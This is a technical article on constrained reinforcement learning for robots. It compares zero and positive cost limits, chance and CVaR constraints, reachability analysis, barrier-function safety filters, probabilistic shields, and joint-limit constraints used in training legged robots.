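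The main theorem covers processes with finitely many states and actions. If each round solves the program exactly, using true costs and returns, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the return also converges to the highest return of any lowest-cost policy. The cost can't rise from one round to the next. If it settled above the minimum, a slight blend of the current policy with a lower-cost one would still fit inside the trust region, and the requirement to achieve a fraction β of the possible reduction would lower the cost further. The argument for the return is similar. Because only a fraction β of the reduction is required, the program can blend the current policy with one that has the lowest cost and a higher return, so the return keeps rising as long as such a policy exists.

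Convergence doesn't mean that the cost reaches zero in any particular round. The theorem also doesn't cover simulated robots, because their states are continuous. For the mixture, a second theorem guarantees only local progress. With exact gradients and a small enough step, the cost falls, and the reward doesn't fall as long as the recovery step wouldn't lower it. In the table above, the recovery step does lower the reward, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the reward.

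### Tests at a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting the cost limit of all ten to zero. They trained each algorithm for 20 million steps with five random seeds. They report safety probability, which is the share of episodes without any violation, and *safe reward*, which is the average return when an episode with a violation counts as 0. Because of that zero, violating the constraint improves the safe reward of a policy with negative returns.

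In Point Goal, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards and vases. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot drives around a circle and must stay within boundaries. RCPO is an early Lagrangian method, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to exclude unsafe policies.

| Algorithm | Point Goal: safety probability, safe reward | Car Circle: safety probability, safe reward |
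|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.68, 1.6 | 0.99, 7.5 |
| CPO | 0.86, −1.3 | 0.99, 0.96 |
| C-TRPO | 0.88, −2.2 | 0.97, 0.54 |
| RCPO | 0.85, −0.01 | 0.90, 10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79, 0.09 | 0.81, 11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47, 1.3 | 0.86, 7.5 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34, 2.2 | 0.96, 8.1 |

On Point Goal, SB-TRPO was the only algorithm in the table with a clearly positive safe reward and more safe episodes than unsafe ones. The algorithms with the fewest unsafe episodes made no progress on the task, and the others that did make progress broke the rule in most episodes. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO matched CPO's safety with about eight times the safe reward, though FOCOPS came close to SB-TRPO on both measures.

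CPO's behaviour fits the explanation about recovery. Videos of its Car Circle policy show the robot shuffling back and forth near the centre, which rarely breaks the rule but earns little reward. Most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction of higher reward or pointed away from it, whereas most of SB-TRPO's were at 60 to 70 degrees to it. But CPO can work with a limit of zero. On a speed-limit task with the one-legged Hopper, it had no violations and earned a reward of 880, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO.

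On the four harder tasks, in which a robot drives to goals or pushes a box, no algorithm had a safety probability above 0.93, and SB-TRPO's was between 0.66 and 0.79. Wagner and colleagues suspect causes that all the methods share, such as noisy gradients and a cost that appears only on contact with a hazard. They recommend adding safeguards during deployment. Some of these tasks may also have no policy with zero violations.

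The comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO because its developers chose β = 0.75 after trying values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the competitors kept their library's default settings apart from the cost limit. The main results also depend heavily on leaving out critics and estimating advantages directly from recorded returns. With critics and the same β, the safe reward on Point Goal rose to 5.0 and the safety probability fell to 0.51. Raising β to 0.8 brought both back to about their previous values, so 0.75 is less universal than its use on every task suggests.

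Other researchers report the same failure of standard methods. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) found that CPO, PCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian didn't get close to zero cost when the limit was zero. He and colleagues had to change the cost function before CPO and PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations.

### The same algorithms with a limit of 15

Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the competitors with a limit of 15:

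| Algorithm | Point Goal: safety probability, safe reward | Car Circle: safety probability, safe reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.69, 0.29 | 0.54, 8.3 |
| C-TRPO | 0.66, 1.2 | 0.69, 11 |
| RCPO | 0.71, 1.0 | 0.61, 9.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.82, −0.18 | 0.44, 6.8 |

The conclusion that the looser limit didn't substantially increase reward on easier tasks holds on Car Circle for RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, whose safe rewards fell, but not for CPO and C-TRPO. Their safe rewards rose from less than 1 to 8.3 and 11, evidently because the zero limit had kept both from learning the task.

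On Point Goal, C-TRPO and RCPO with a cost limit of 15 came close to SB-TRPO's 0.68 and 1.6. The remaining differences are about as large as the spread between training runs. For that task, training an ordinary algorithm with a positive limit seems workable even if the required cost is zero.

But the right limit depends on the task. With the limit of 15, all four algorithms violated the constraint in at least 99% of episodes on the speed-limit task with the Swimmer robot, because a robot can commit small violations in every episode and still stay within the limit. Wagner and colleagues estimate that learning requires an average cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the circle and speed-limit tasks.

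### When zero is out of reach

A ban can be impossible to satisfy even for a perfect learner. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, define the *minimal budget* of an action as the smallest number of violations that the agent can be certain of not exceeding if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [v + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

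where v is 1 if the move from s to s′ can involve a violation and 0 otherwise. A limit of zero is attainable from a state only if some action there has a minimal budget of 0. The maximum covers every next state with a positive probability, so a one-in-a-billion gust of wind counts as much as a certain one.

Under many common models of noise, no controller can guarantee a cost of zero. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) points out that when the disturbance is normally distributed, no controller can keep a system inside a bounded region with certainty, even if it knows exactly how the system behaves. The paper therefore allows a small probability of leaving the region at any time during the run. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) aims to enforce hard constraints in unknown, noisy environments but states that it can't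 give a deterministic guarantee there.

The policy can itself be the source of the noise. Robots in these tests usually draw their actions from a normal distribution. Suppose the policy picks the forefinger's angle this way, with a mean of 4 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The angle then exceeds 10 degrees at only 0.13% of steps, but the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is 74%. Even with a mean of 0, that chance is about 0.06%. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) explains that a random policy is certain to be safe only if every action it could draw is safe, and that it isn't always easy to build such a policy that also needs little computation to run. After training, a designer can always use the mean action instead, but that is a different policy and has to be tested separately.

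If zero cost is unattainable, a CMDP with a limit of zero has no feasible policy and no criterion for choosing the best infeasible one. SB-TRPO has an advantage in this case because its theorem still guarantees the lowest achievable cost.

### How much a clean test proves

A test without violations doesn't show that their probability is zero. If each episode has a probability p of a violation, the chance of n episodes without one is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same formula for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

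Wagner and colleagues averaged their measures over the last 50 episodes of each training run, so a policy with a perfect score in one run could still violate the constraint in 6% of episodes. Pooling five perfect runs lowers that figure to 1.2%, but this is an average over five different policies. A tester would need 3 million episodes without a violation to show, with the same confidence, that a robot hand breaks the rule in fewer than one in a million episodes. At 50 seconds per episode, that would take almost five years. The test conditions would also have to match the conditions in which the hand is used.

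*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) found that random testing can miss an agent's failures entirely, sometimes even when it uses as much computation as training did. The paper proposes testing agents in situations where failure is likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate for that selection. In its experiments, this method found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours instead of days.

### Choosing between a ban and an allowance

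A positive limit is right when harm adds up and some of it is acceptable, as with battery use and wear. It is also right for slips that a machine can easily recover from, since a ban would make the agent give up any amount of reward to avoid a single slip. Hard rules can even stop a machine from working. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock, in which a system's own safety filter leaves it stuck, among the open problems of methods that block unsafe actions.

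For collisions with people, a limit of zero matches the intended requirement much better than a limit of 25. Under a limit of 25, the best policy uses the whole allowance whenever doing so increases its reward.

The strongest argument against a zero limit is that nobody applies it literally. A car allowed no risk of collision could never drive. Minimising the cost first and considering the reward second doesn't solve this, because the agent would give up nearly all its usefulness to reduce a risk from 1.0 to 0.9 in a million. People accept some risk from every machine they use, and for a catastrophic failure it seems more honest to state that risk as a maximum chance of any violation per episode or per year. This limit is above zero, but its size depends on how serious the harm is, not on what an algorithm needs in order to learn.

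The cost limit used in training can differ from the actual requirement. A team that wants no violations may get a better policy by training with a small positive limit, as the Point Goal results suggest. A team that tolerates some violations may train with a stricter limit to leave a margin. In both cases, the policy has to pass a test against the original requirement. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the team also needs a safeguard that works while the machine is running. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating a Lagrangian method as such a safeguard.

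## Which other formulations restrict violations more tightly than an average?

A limit of 25 on the average accepts 25 violations in every episode, and it also accepts 1,000 violations in one episode out of forty. Stricter formulations look at more than the mean. The table applies several of them to the three policies that all average 25, where N is the number of violations in a 1,000-step episode:

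| Policy | Mean of N | Chance that N exceeds 25 | 95% quantile of N | Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 | 0% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Occasional | 25 | 10% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Rare | 25 | 2.5% | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

A *chance constraint* sets a budget d for each episode and limits how often the episode's cost may exceed it:

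P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … > d) ≤ δ

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) developed policy-gradient algorithms for constraints of this kind. With an undiscounted indicator cost, a budget of 25 and δ = 5%, at most one episode in twenty may contain more than 25 violations. The steady and rare policies satisfy this constraint, but the occasional policy does not. With a budget of zero, the constraint limits the chance of any violation, and only the rare policy satisfies it. Control engineers call this version a *joint chance constraint*.

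A chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget but not by how much, so it isn't stricter than an average in every respect. A policy with 25 violations in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest satisfies a constraint that 95% of episodes stay within a budget of 25, although it averages about 74 violations per episode.

Chance constraints are also harder to learn from, because a critic predicts sums of per-step costs and the probability of at least one violation is not such a sum. Wachi and colleagues report that most methods avoid the problem by assuming simple dynamics or by limiting the expected number of violations instead. Limiting the expected number is safe, but *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) found that it can produce policies much safer than the constraint requires, which reduces reward.

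No substitute is needed if the state includes a memory of past violations. Suppose the state records whether the episode has already contained a violation, and only the first violation has a cost of 1. The expected total cost then equals the probability in the constraint. For a budget of 25, the state must include a running count, and only the 26th violation has a cost. The policy needs this information too, which is why *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets policies depend on parameters of the episode so far as well as on the current state.

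The constraint also creates a bad incentive. Once an episode has failed, further violations carry no penalty, so if a robot hand's finger slips past 10 degrees, the constraint no longer discourages leaving it there. If failed episodes earn more reward, the optimal policy will fail as often as δ allows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for controllers that minimise operating costs over both safe and unsafe runs. It proposes minimising the operating costs of safe runs only, because a quadcopter's battery use doesn't matter if it crashes, and shows that the new problem is again a CMDP, with a larger state.

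A *quantile constraint* expresses a chance constraint in units of cost. The 95% quantile of N is the smallest number that N doesn't exceed in at least 95% of episodes. This quantile is at most 25 exactly when the chance of exceeding 25 is at most 5%. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to build a Lagrangian method. The method learns the distribution of the summed cost instead of only its mean, estimates the quantile from that distribution and penalises the policy based on the estimate. The resulting policy met the chance constraint after training.

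Quantiles can change abruptly with an indicator cost. If the occasional policy's bad episodes became slightly rarer than one in twenty, its 95% quantile would drop from 250 to 0, even though those episodes would be just as bad.

### Averaging over the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst share ε of episodes. It therefore depends on how bad those episodes are. Keswani and colleagues write it as

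CVaR_ε = (1/ε) ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, for τ from 1 − ε to 1

where F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of the cost. With ε = 5%, the steady policy has a CVaR of 25. The occasional policy has 250, because bad episodes fill the entire worst 5%. For the rare policy, half of the worst 5% have 1,000 violations and the other half have none, so the CVaR is 500. Only the steady policy satisfies a CVaR limit of 25. CVaR is never lower than the mean or the matching quantile, so a limit of 25 on it also enforces a limit of 25 on both.

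The exact definition of CVaR matters when costs are indicators. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the quantile. This agrees with the integral when costs vary continuously. For the rare policy, however, the quantile is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the verbal definition gives 25, which is the average over all episodes and does not reflect the tail risk at all.

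A limit on the mean controls the tail only weakly. If costs are never negative and their mean is at most β, CVaR can be as high as β/ε. With β = 25 and ε = 0.05, that maximum is 500, which the rare policy reaches.

To estimate CVaR, Keswani and colleagues train a critic that predicts the quantiles of future cost, then average its predictions over the upper tail, the worst fraction ε of outcomes. They prove that the error in this estimate is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. With δ = 2 and ε = 5%, CVaR could be off by as much as 9 or so. CVaR is also hard to measure because tail events are rare, and the worst 5% of a batch of 30 episodes is only one or two.

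Their algorithm had the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the Ant speed-limit task, it earned a reward of 3,104 at an average cost of 3.6, compared with 1,707 and 13.7 for an ordinary Lagrangian version of the same base algorithm. Some of that gain probably comes from a new way of training the reward critics, which is unrelated to CVaR. The average cost of 3.6 was also far below the limit of 25, which shows that a tail limit can leave much of the allowance unused.

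### Putting the remaining allowance in the state

A stricter rule requires every episode, not just most of them, to stay within the budget:

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) = 1

With an undiscounted indicator cost and a budget of 25, no episode may contain more than 25 violations. Of the three policies, only the steady one complies, although it has violations in every episode.

A policy that sees only the hand and the ball can't follow such a rule efficiently, because it doesn't know how many violations have already occurred. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining allowance z to the state. It starts at d and changes at each step:

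z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

An episode stays within its budget as long as z, the budget remaining, never becomes negative. Sauté RL removes the separate constraint and changes the reward to penalise the policy once the budget is used up, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. The hand can splay its finger for a difficult catch early in an episode and become more careful as the budget runs out.

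Dividing by γ makes the allowance grow over time, so, as with any discounted limit, a policy that obeys the rule early can break it much more often later. An undiscounted allowance, which only goes down, is the safer choice for episodes of fixed length.

Including the allowance in the state also lets a designer change the budget without retraining the policy. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained an agent that takes the budget as an input. They penalise only the expected cost above the budget, E[max(N − d, 0)]. With a budget of 25, this excess is 0 for the steady policy, 22.5 for the occasional one and 24.4 for the rare one. An episode with no violations counts the same as one with 25, so good episodes can't compensate for bad ones.

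On CarGoal1, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared this agent with a version that constrained only the mean cost. That version stayed slightly below the budget on average but often exceeded it in individual episodes, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The stricter agent's expected excess was almost zero, and its return was only a little lower. They also report that the stricter agent beat every baseline on 16 navigation tasks, although the benchmark uses mean cost to evaluate policies.

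But tracking the remaining allowance is not always enough to stay within it. Suppose the finger is at 20 degrees, returns at 2 degrees per step and has three violations left. It will be out of range at 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 degrees, which makes five violations. The policy should have turned the finger back earlier, which requires predicting how many violations the return will add.

### When a violation is already unavoidable

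*State-wise constraints* apply at each step instead of to a sum, for example c(s_t) ≤ ξ for every t. With an indicator cost and any ξ below 1, this forbids all violations, as does a cost limit of zero. With a graded cost such as speed, ξ can also change over time. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that varies along a road.

Consider a joint at 9 degrees that is moving outwards at 100 degrees per second. Its motor can slow it by at most 2,000 degrees per second squared. The stopping distance is

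v²/(2a) = 100²/(2 × 2,000) = 2.5 degrees

so the joint will reach 11.5 degrees whatever the policy does. Its indicator cost is still 0. By the time the cost becomes 1, about a hundredth of a second later, the mistake lies in the past. The last chance to stay within range at that speed was at 7.5 degrees.

*Reachability analysis* identifies such states. It starts from the signed function h(s), which for the joint is |angle| − 10 and is positive only when the system violates the rule. The *worst future value* under a policy π is

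V_h^π(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t)

and V_h*(s) is the lowest worst value that any policy can achieve from s. If V_h*(s) ≤ 0, some policy can keep the system safe forever. These states form the *feasible set*, which is the viability kernel from the theorem on penalties. Here is what full braking achieves:

| Angle | Outward speed (degrees per second) | Indicator cost now | h now | Furthest angle | V_h* |
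|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0 | 0 | −1 | 9° | −1 |
| 9° | 60 | 0 | −1 | 9.9° | −0.1 |
| 9° | 100 | 0 | −1 | 11.5° | 1.5 |
| 7° | 100 | 0 | −3 | 9.5° | −0.5 |

An ordinary cost critic would also predict a future cost for the joint in the third row. But its prediction depends on the current policy, so it also predicts a cost in the second row if the policy brakes badly. V_h* depends only on what the motor can do. It also measures the worst violation, however long it lasts, whereas a critic adds up violations over time.

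A learner can estimate the worst future value one step at a time, much as it estimates a sum. If action a leads from s to s′, then

Q_h(s, a) = max(h(s), V_h*(s′)), with V_h*(s) = min over a of Q_h(s, a)

An indicator can replace h in these equations. V_h* is then 0 in the feasible set and 1 outside it, so it identifies the same feasible states but no longer measures how close the joint is to violating the constraint.

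Exact calculations need a model of the system, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025) acknowledge in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid over a joint's angle and speed has 10,000 points, but a grid over the 398 numbers in the robot hand's state would be far too large for any computer. However, one calculation covers every starting state and the worst disturbance within stated bounds.

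Mballo and colleagues also combine reachability with an allowance. They add a variable that measures how long the system has violated a lower-priority rule, which is equivalent to summing an indicator over time. For example, a designer could require that the finger never hit its mechanical stop at 20 degrees and spend at most half a second beyond 10 degrees. The calculation finds the states from which the system can reach its target within both restrictions. They prove that a time allowance of zero gives the ordinary feasible set. Their simulated examples include the emergency descent of an aircraft after engine failure.

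### Safe Score Matching

Neural networks can approximate V_h* when a grid would be too large. *Safe Score Matching* (Li et al., September 2026) trains a safety critic to predict Q_h and uses it to switch between two objectives. When the critic predicts Q_h ≤ 0 for at least one action, the method trains the policy to earn more reward using such actions. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and trains the policy to reduce the worst future violation. The policy therefore has a sensible objective even from an infeasible start, which it would not have in a CMDP with a limit of zero.

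The policy is a *diffusion model*, a neural network that refines random numbers into an action, here in five steps. Safe actions often form separate groups. For example, a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two would hit it. A diffusion model can represent both options, unlike the single normal distribution that most policies use.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two speed-limit tasks with five training runs each. CAL and ALGD are Lagrangian methods with a cost limit of 25. RAC and RESPO use reachability with ordinary policies.

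| Method | HalfCheetah: reward, cost | Swimmer: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 2,754, 0.0 | 45, 0.5 |
| CAL | 2,631, 28.3 | 31, 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695, 42.0 | 49, 6.5 |
| RAC | 5,014, 391.7 | 75, 14.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323, 8.4 | 37, 8.4 |

Safe Score Matching had the lowest cost on both tasks, with little loss of reward. RESPO trained for ten times as many steps as the others. A state-wise formulation does not prevent violations if training fails. In two of RAC's five HalfCheetah runs, the multiplier fell to about zero and the robot broke the speed limit at almost every step.

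On a version of CarGoal1 with a fixed layout, Safe Score Matching had an average cost of 1.00, and 93.5% of episodes were free of violations. Even with a hard constraint in the formulation, about one episode in fifteen had a violation. A diffusion policy with an ordinary Lagrangian method and a limit of zero did almost as well, with a cost of 1.27 and a slightly higher reward. The same Lagrangian method with a normal distribution instead of a diffusion model had a cost of 5.67 and a much lower reward. Most of the improvement on this task seems to come from the diffusion model, not from reachability.

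The method's main weakness is its safety critic, which can mistake unsafe actions for safe ones. If the critic's error never exceeds some number e, the program can prevent this by requiring Q_h ≤ −e instead of Q_h ≤ 0. But Li and colleagues have no way to establish e, so they used a threshold of zero. In a quadrotor simulation, 2.2% of 500 test episodes contained a violation when the critic compared eight candidate actions. When it compared 32, none did, but the quadrotor ended further from its target. The theory also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the method hasn't yet run on a physical robot.

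### Barrier functions

Safe Score Matching influences which actions the policy learns, whereas a *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into three parts: a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to intervene. Most filters leave the proposed action alone while the margin is large enough and correct it otherwise.

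Many filters rely on a *control barrier function* B(s), which is at most 0 in a chosen set of safe states. In discrete time, the filter allows an action only if it leads to a state s′ with

B(s′) ≤ (1 − η)B(s)

for some η between 0 and 1. If B(s) is at most 0, B(s′) is too, so a system that starts in the set stays there. Control theorists call this *forward invariance*. A small η also restricts how quickly the system may approach the boundary.

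For a joint that moves outwards, a suitable function is B = angle + speed²/4,000 − 10, where speed²/4,000 is the stopping distance. Suppose the joint is at 7 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the filter checks every hundredth of a second, and the policy's action would keep the speed constant. The joint would reach 8 degrees with B = 0.5, so the filter must intervene. With η = 1, the minimum braking needed is about 950 degrees per second squared. With η = 0.2, it is about 1,780, close to the motor's maximum.

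The angle alone would be a poor barrier function. If the joint is at 9 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, full braking brings it to 9.9 degrees at the next check, so an acceptable action exists. One step later, even full braking takes the joint to 10.6 degrees, and no acceptable action remains. Mballo and colleagues note that barrier functions are hard to construct, particularly when motors have limited force, and that conflicting safety rules can also leave a filter with no acceptable action.

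The filter has to predict the effect of each action, so it needs a model of the system as well as a barrier function. For many mechanical systems, a computer can then find the smallest correction in real time by solving an optimisation problem.

Uncertainty about the model makes the filter more cautious. If a designer can rely on only half the motor's braking force, the assumed stopping distance at 100 degrees per second doubles to 5 degrees. The filter must then start to brake at 5 degrees instead of 7.5, even if the motor proves as strong as expected. This rules out some fast catches that would have been safe.

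Filters can also interfere with learning. When a filter replaces several different proposed actions with the same fallback, they all have the same outcome, so the learner can't tell which was best. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a related error, in which the learner updates its policy as if it had chosen the corrected action.

Cao and colleagues replace the abrupt switch with a gradual mixture of the proposed action and the fallback action:

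executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × fallback action

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated risk. At λ = 0.75, the variance of the policy's random actions is a sixteenth of its usual value, so the robot also explores less near danger. As long as λ is below 1, the learning algorithm can calculate how the policy's proposed action affected the result. The method needs a reliable fallback policy for every state, and its formula for λ relies on approximations. Besides running simulations, the team trained a physical cart to balance a pole.

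### Shields with an allowance for risk

A *shield* restricts the agent to actions that satisfy a formal safety requirement. Ordinary shields classify each action in each state as safe or unsafe. They do not allow even a small risk, so they can block every useful action in a noisy environment.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce a joint chance constraint with a shield. Their agent must keep the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state at or below p. The method has three stages:

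1. For each state s, compute β(s), an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from there.
2. Add a *safety level* q to the state, which is the risk that the agent may still take. It starts at p.
3. At each step, let the agent choose an action and a safety level for every possible next state. The average of the new levels, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed q, and no level may be below β for its state.

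Suppose q is 5% and an action leads to a risky state with probability 20% and otherwise to a safe one. If β is 10% in the risky state and 0 in the safe one, the action uses at least 0.2 × 10% = 2%, so the shield allows it. The agent can give the remaining 3% to either state. An action that leads to the risky state with probability 60% uses at least 6%, so the agent can't choose it with certainty. The agent can still choose that action with probability 5/6 if the alternative carries no risk, because the average is then 5%.

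The allowance in Sauté RL records the cost that an episode has already incurred, while this safety level divides up future risk, and the agent decides where the risk is worth taking. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that bases its choices on the state and safety level keeps the probability of failure at or below p. This guarantee also holds during training. The best policy under the shield earns nearly as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and the difference shrinks as the bounds β become more accurate.

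"Safe throughout training" still means safe with a stated probability. If the allowed probability of failure per episode, p, is 1%, 10,000 training episodes could include 100 failures on average. If p is zero, the method is almost identical to an ordinary shield.

The proof requires a finite number of states and known probabilities for the events that affect safety. A robot hand with continuous joint angles meets neither condition without a simplified model. *ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model because it learns a critic that estimates the risk under a backup policy. Its guarantee therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, which is likely to be lowest early in training. Its theory also covers only deterministic environments.

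## How are joint limits enforced on robots?

The Safety Joint rule exists only in a simulator, but physical robots have similar limits on the angle, speed and torque of each joint. Engineers enforce these limits in two ways. They can assign a cost to leaving the allowed range during training, so that the policy learns to stay inside it. They can also convert the policy's outputs into motor commands that cannot take the joint out of its range.

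### Eleven constraints for walking robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained legged robots with three reward terms and eleven constraints. The rewards are for following a commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. Six constraints limit the probability of an event, using indicator costs, and five limit the average of a measured quantity:

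| Probabilistic constraints | Average constraints |
|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range | Body velocity in directions nobody commanded |
| Joint speed out of range | Sliding speed of feet on the ground |
| Joint torque out of range | Foot clearance at the top of a step |
| Contact by any part except the feet | Maximum foot height |
| Body height or tilt out of range | Asymmetry between left and right |
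| Feet out of time with the chosen gait | |

Indicator costs are used for rules that should hold at every step. Feet always slide a little on slippery ground, so a rule against any sliding would make no sense, and a limit on the average sliding speed in metres per second works better.

The speed and torque ranges come from the robot's URDF, a standard description file that lists the properties of each joint. The angle ranges can come from there too, but an engineer may prefer narrower ones that make the robot's walk look better. For the humanoid Atlas, Kim and colleagues set the hip ranges by watching online videos of the robot.

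Each joint out of range adds 1/12 to the cost, because the robots have 12 driven joints. The limit for each of the three joint constraints is 0.025. Kim and colleagues would have preferred zero, but found it hard to satisfy with a policy that acts partly at random. The limit allows joints to be out of range 2.5% of the time on average, so one joint can be out of range at 30% of steps if the other eleven always stay in range.

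### A barrier that moves with the policy

CPO's computing time grows with the number of constraints, so Kim and colleagues adapted IPO, the older algorithm with a logarithmic barrier. For each constraint k, it adds this term to the objective:

log(d_k − J_k)/t

where J_k is the discounted cost, d_k the limit and t a constant. With γ = 0.99, a rate of 0.025 becomes a discounted limit of 2.5.

The logarithm has no value when the cost is over the limit, as it usually is for an untrained robot. Kim and colleagues therefore raise the limit temporarily to

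max(d_k, J_k + αd_k)

With their setting of α = 0.02, a policy with a cost of 40 gets a limit of 40.05. The slope of the barrier acts as a penalty weight that pushes the cost down, and the limit falls with the cost until the limit reaches 2.5. With t = 100, and ignoring how the program rescales its advantages, the weight is 0.01 for a policy with a cost of 1.5 and 0.2 for any policy with a cost above 2.5, however large the violation.

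Each constraint also needs predictions of its future cost. A single network with one output per constraint needed 0.1 million parameters, compared with 1 million for separate networks, and achieved a similar final reward.

### From simulation to hiking trails

The method worked in simulation for six four-legged robots and Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. Kim and colleagues then ran the controllers on two physical robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, without further training. Raibo climbed slippery slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 metre per second.

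They also checked the joint constraints on about 25 minutes of Raibo's outdoor sensor data. The cost was 0.007 for angle, 0.001 for speed and 0.002 for torque, all well below 0.025. An angle cost of 0.007 means that at least one joint was out of range between 0.7% and 8.4% of the time, depending on how often several joints were out of range at once.

This check matters because the constraints applied to a "teacher" policy, not directly to the controller on the robot. The teacher could use information available only in the simulator, such as ground friction. The robot's controller is a "student" policy that learned to imitate the teacher from sensor readings alone, and imitation doesn't guarantee that the student meets the same limits.

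### How much tuning the constraints saved

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained Raibo on rewards alone, using twelve carefully tuned terms based on two earlier studies. When they applied both designs to Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs, the constrained version still walked well, while the reward-only version walked badly and bent its joints far from their usual positions. The size of the reward terms had changed with the robot, so the old weights were no longer suitable.

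In a smaller example, a robot had to trot without touching the ground with its body or sliding its feet. Adding one constraint at a time took three training runs. Tuning penalties took nine, and the resulting robot moved slightly worse. The number of tuning runs depends on the search, which started each penalty weight at 1 or 100 and changed it by factors of 10 or 100, so an engineer with better first guesses would have needed fewer.

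Using three reward terms instead of twelve saves the designer some work, but less than it seems, because the designer also has to choose eleven limits. Some of these limits came from logs of earlier training, and several changed with the size of the robot. Limits in physical units are still easier to choose than penalty weights.

### Training from constraints alone

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi et al., 2025) uses no separate reward to train Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic, wheeled legs, to stand up from an arbitrary pose. The learner maximises only a weighted sum of the constraint functions, and a Lagrangian method adjusts the weights.

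Each constraint function g must have an expected discounted sum of at least zero. Three of them are indicators with a minus sign:

- g_fall = −I(robot has fallen) at the last step, and 0 before
- g_contact = −I(body touches the floor)
- g_swing = −I(hip joint turns faster than 2.0 rad/s)

These constraints amount to indicator costs with a limit of zero. A fall or a fast swing ends the episode, so each can count only once. Ishihara and colleagues do not describe body contact as ending the episode, and they report it as a percentage of the task. The other constraints require the legs to be within a thousandth of a radian or a metre of their target positions at the end, and the body to be level.

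The multipliers changed as the theory of zero limits predicts. Those for body contact and swinging rose gradually throughout training. The multiplier for keeping the body level, a constraint with a small positive tolerance, rose and then fell once the robot had learned to stay level.

With all five kinds of constraint, the highest hip speed averaged 1.7 rad/s over ten simulated runs, compared with 8.9 rad/s without the swing and level-body constraints. The evidence for the contact constraint is less convincing. Adding it to the pose and fall constraints cut floor contact from 0.5% to 0.1%, but with all five kinds of constraint it was 0.6%, about the same as without the contact constraint.

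On the physical robot, the policy stood up from all 19 starting poses, nine of them harder than those in the simulation tests. This is good evidence that the policy completes its task, but Ishihara and colleagues don't report joint speeds or body contact for these trials. In simulation, five hand-designed reward functions did worse than even a version with only the pose and fall constraints. Ishihara and colleagues accept that a suitable reward may exist, and that a task such as walking as fast as possible still needs a reward.

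### Making the loss depend on the size of the violation

Ending an episode at 2.0 rad/s treats a swing at 2.1 like a swing at 5. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "Constraints as Terminations"), instead turn each violation into a probability δ of losing all future reward:

δ = max over i of p_i · min(1, excess_i / worst_i)

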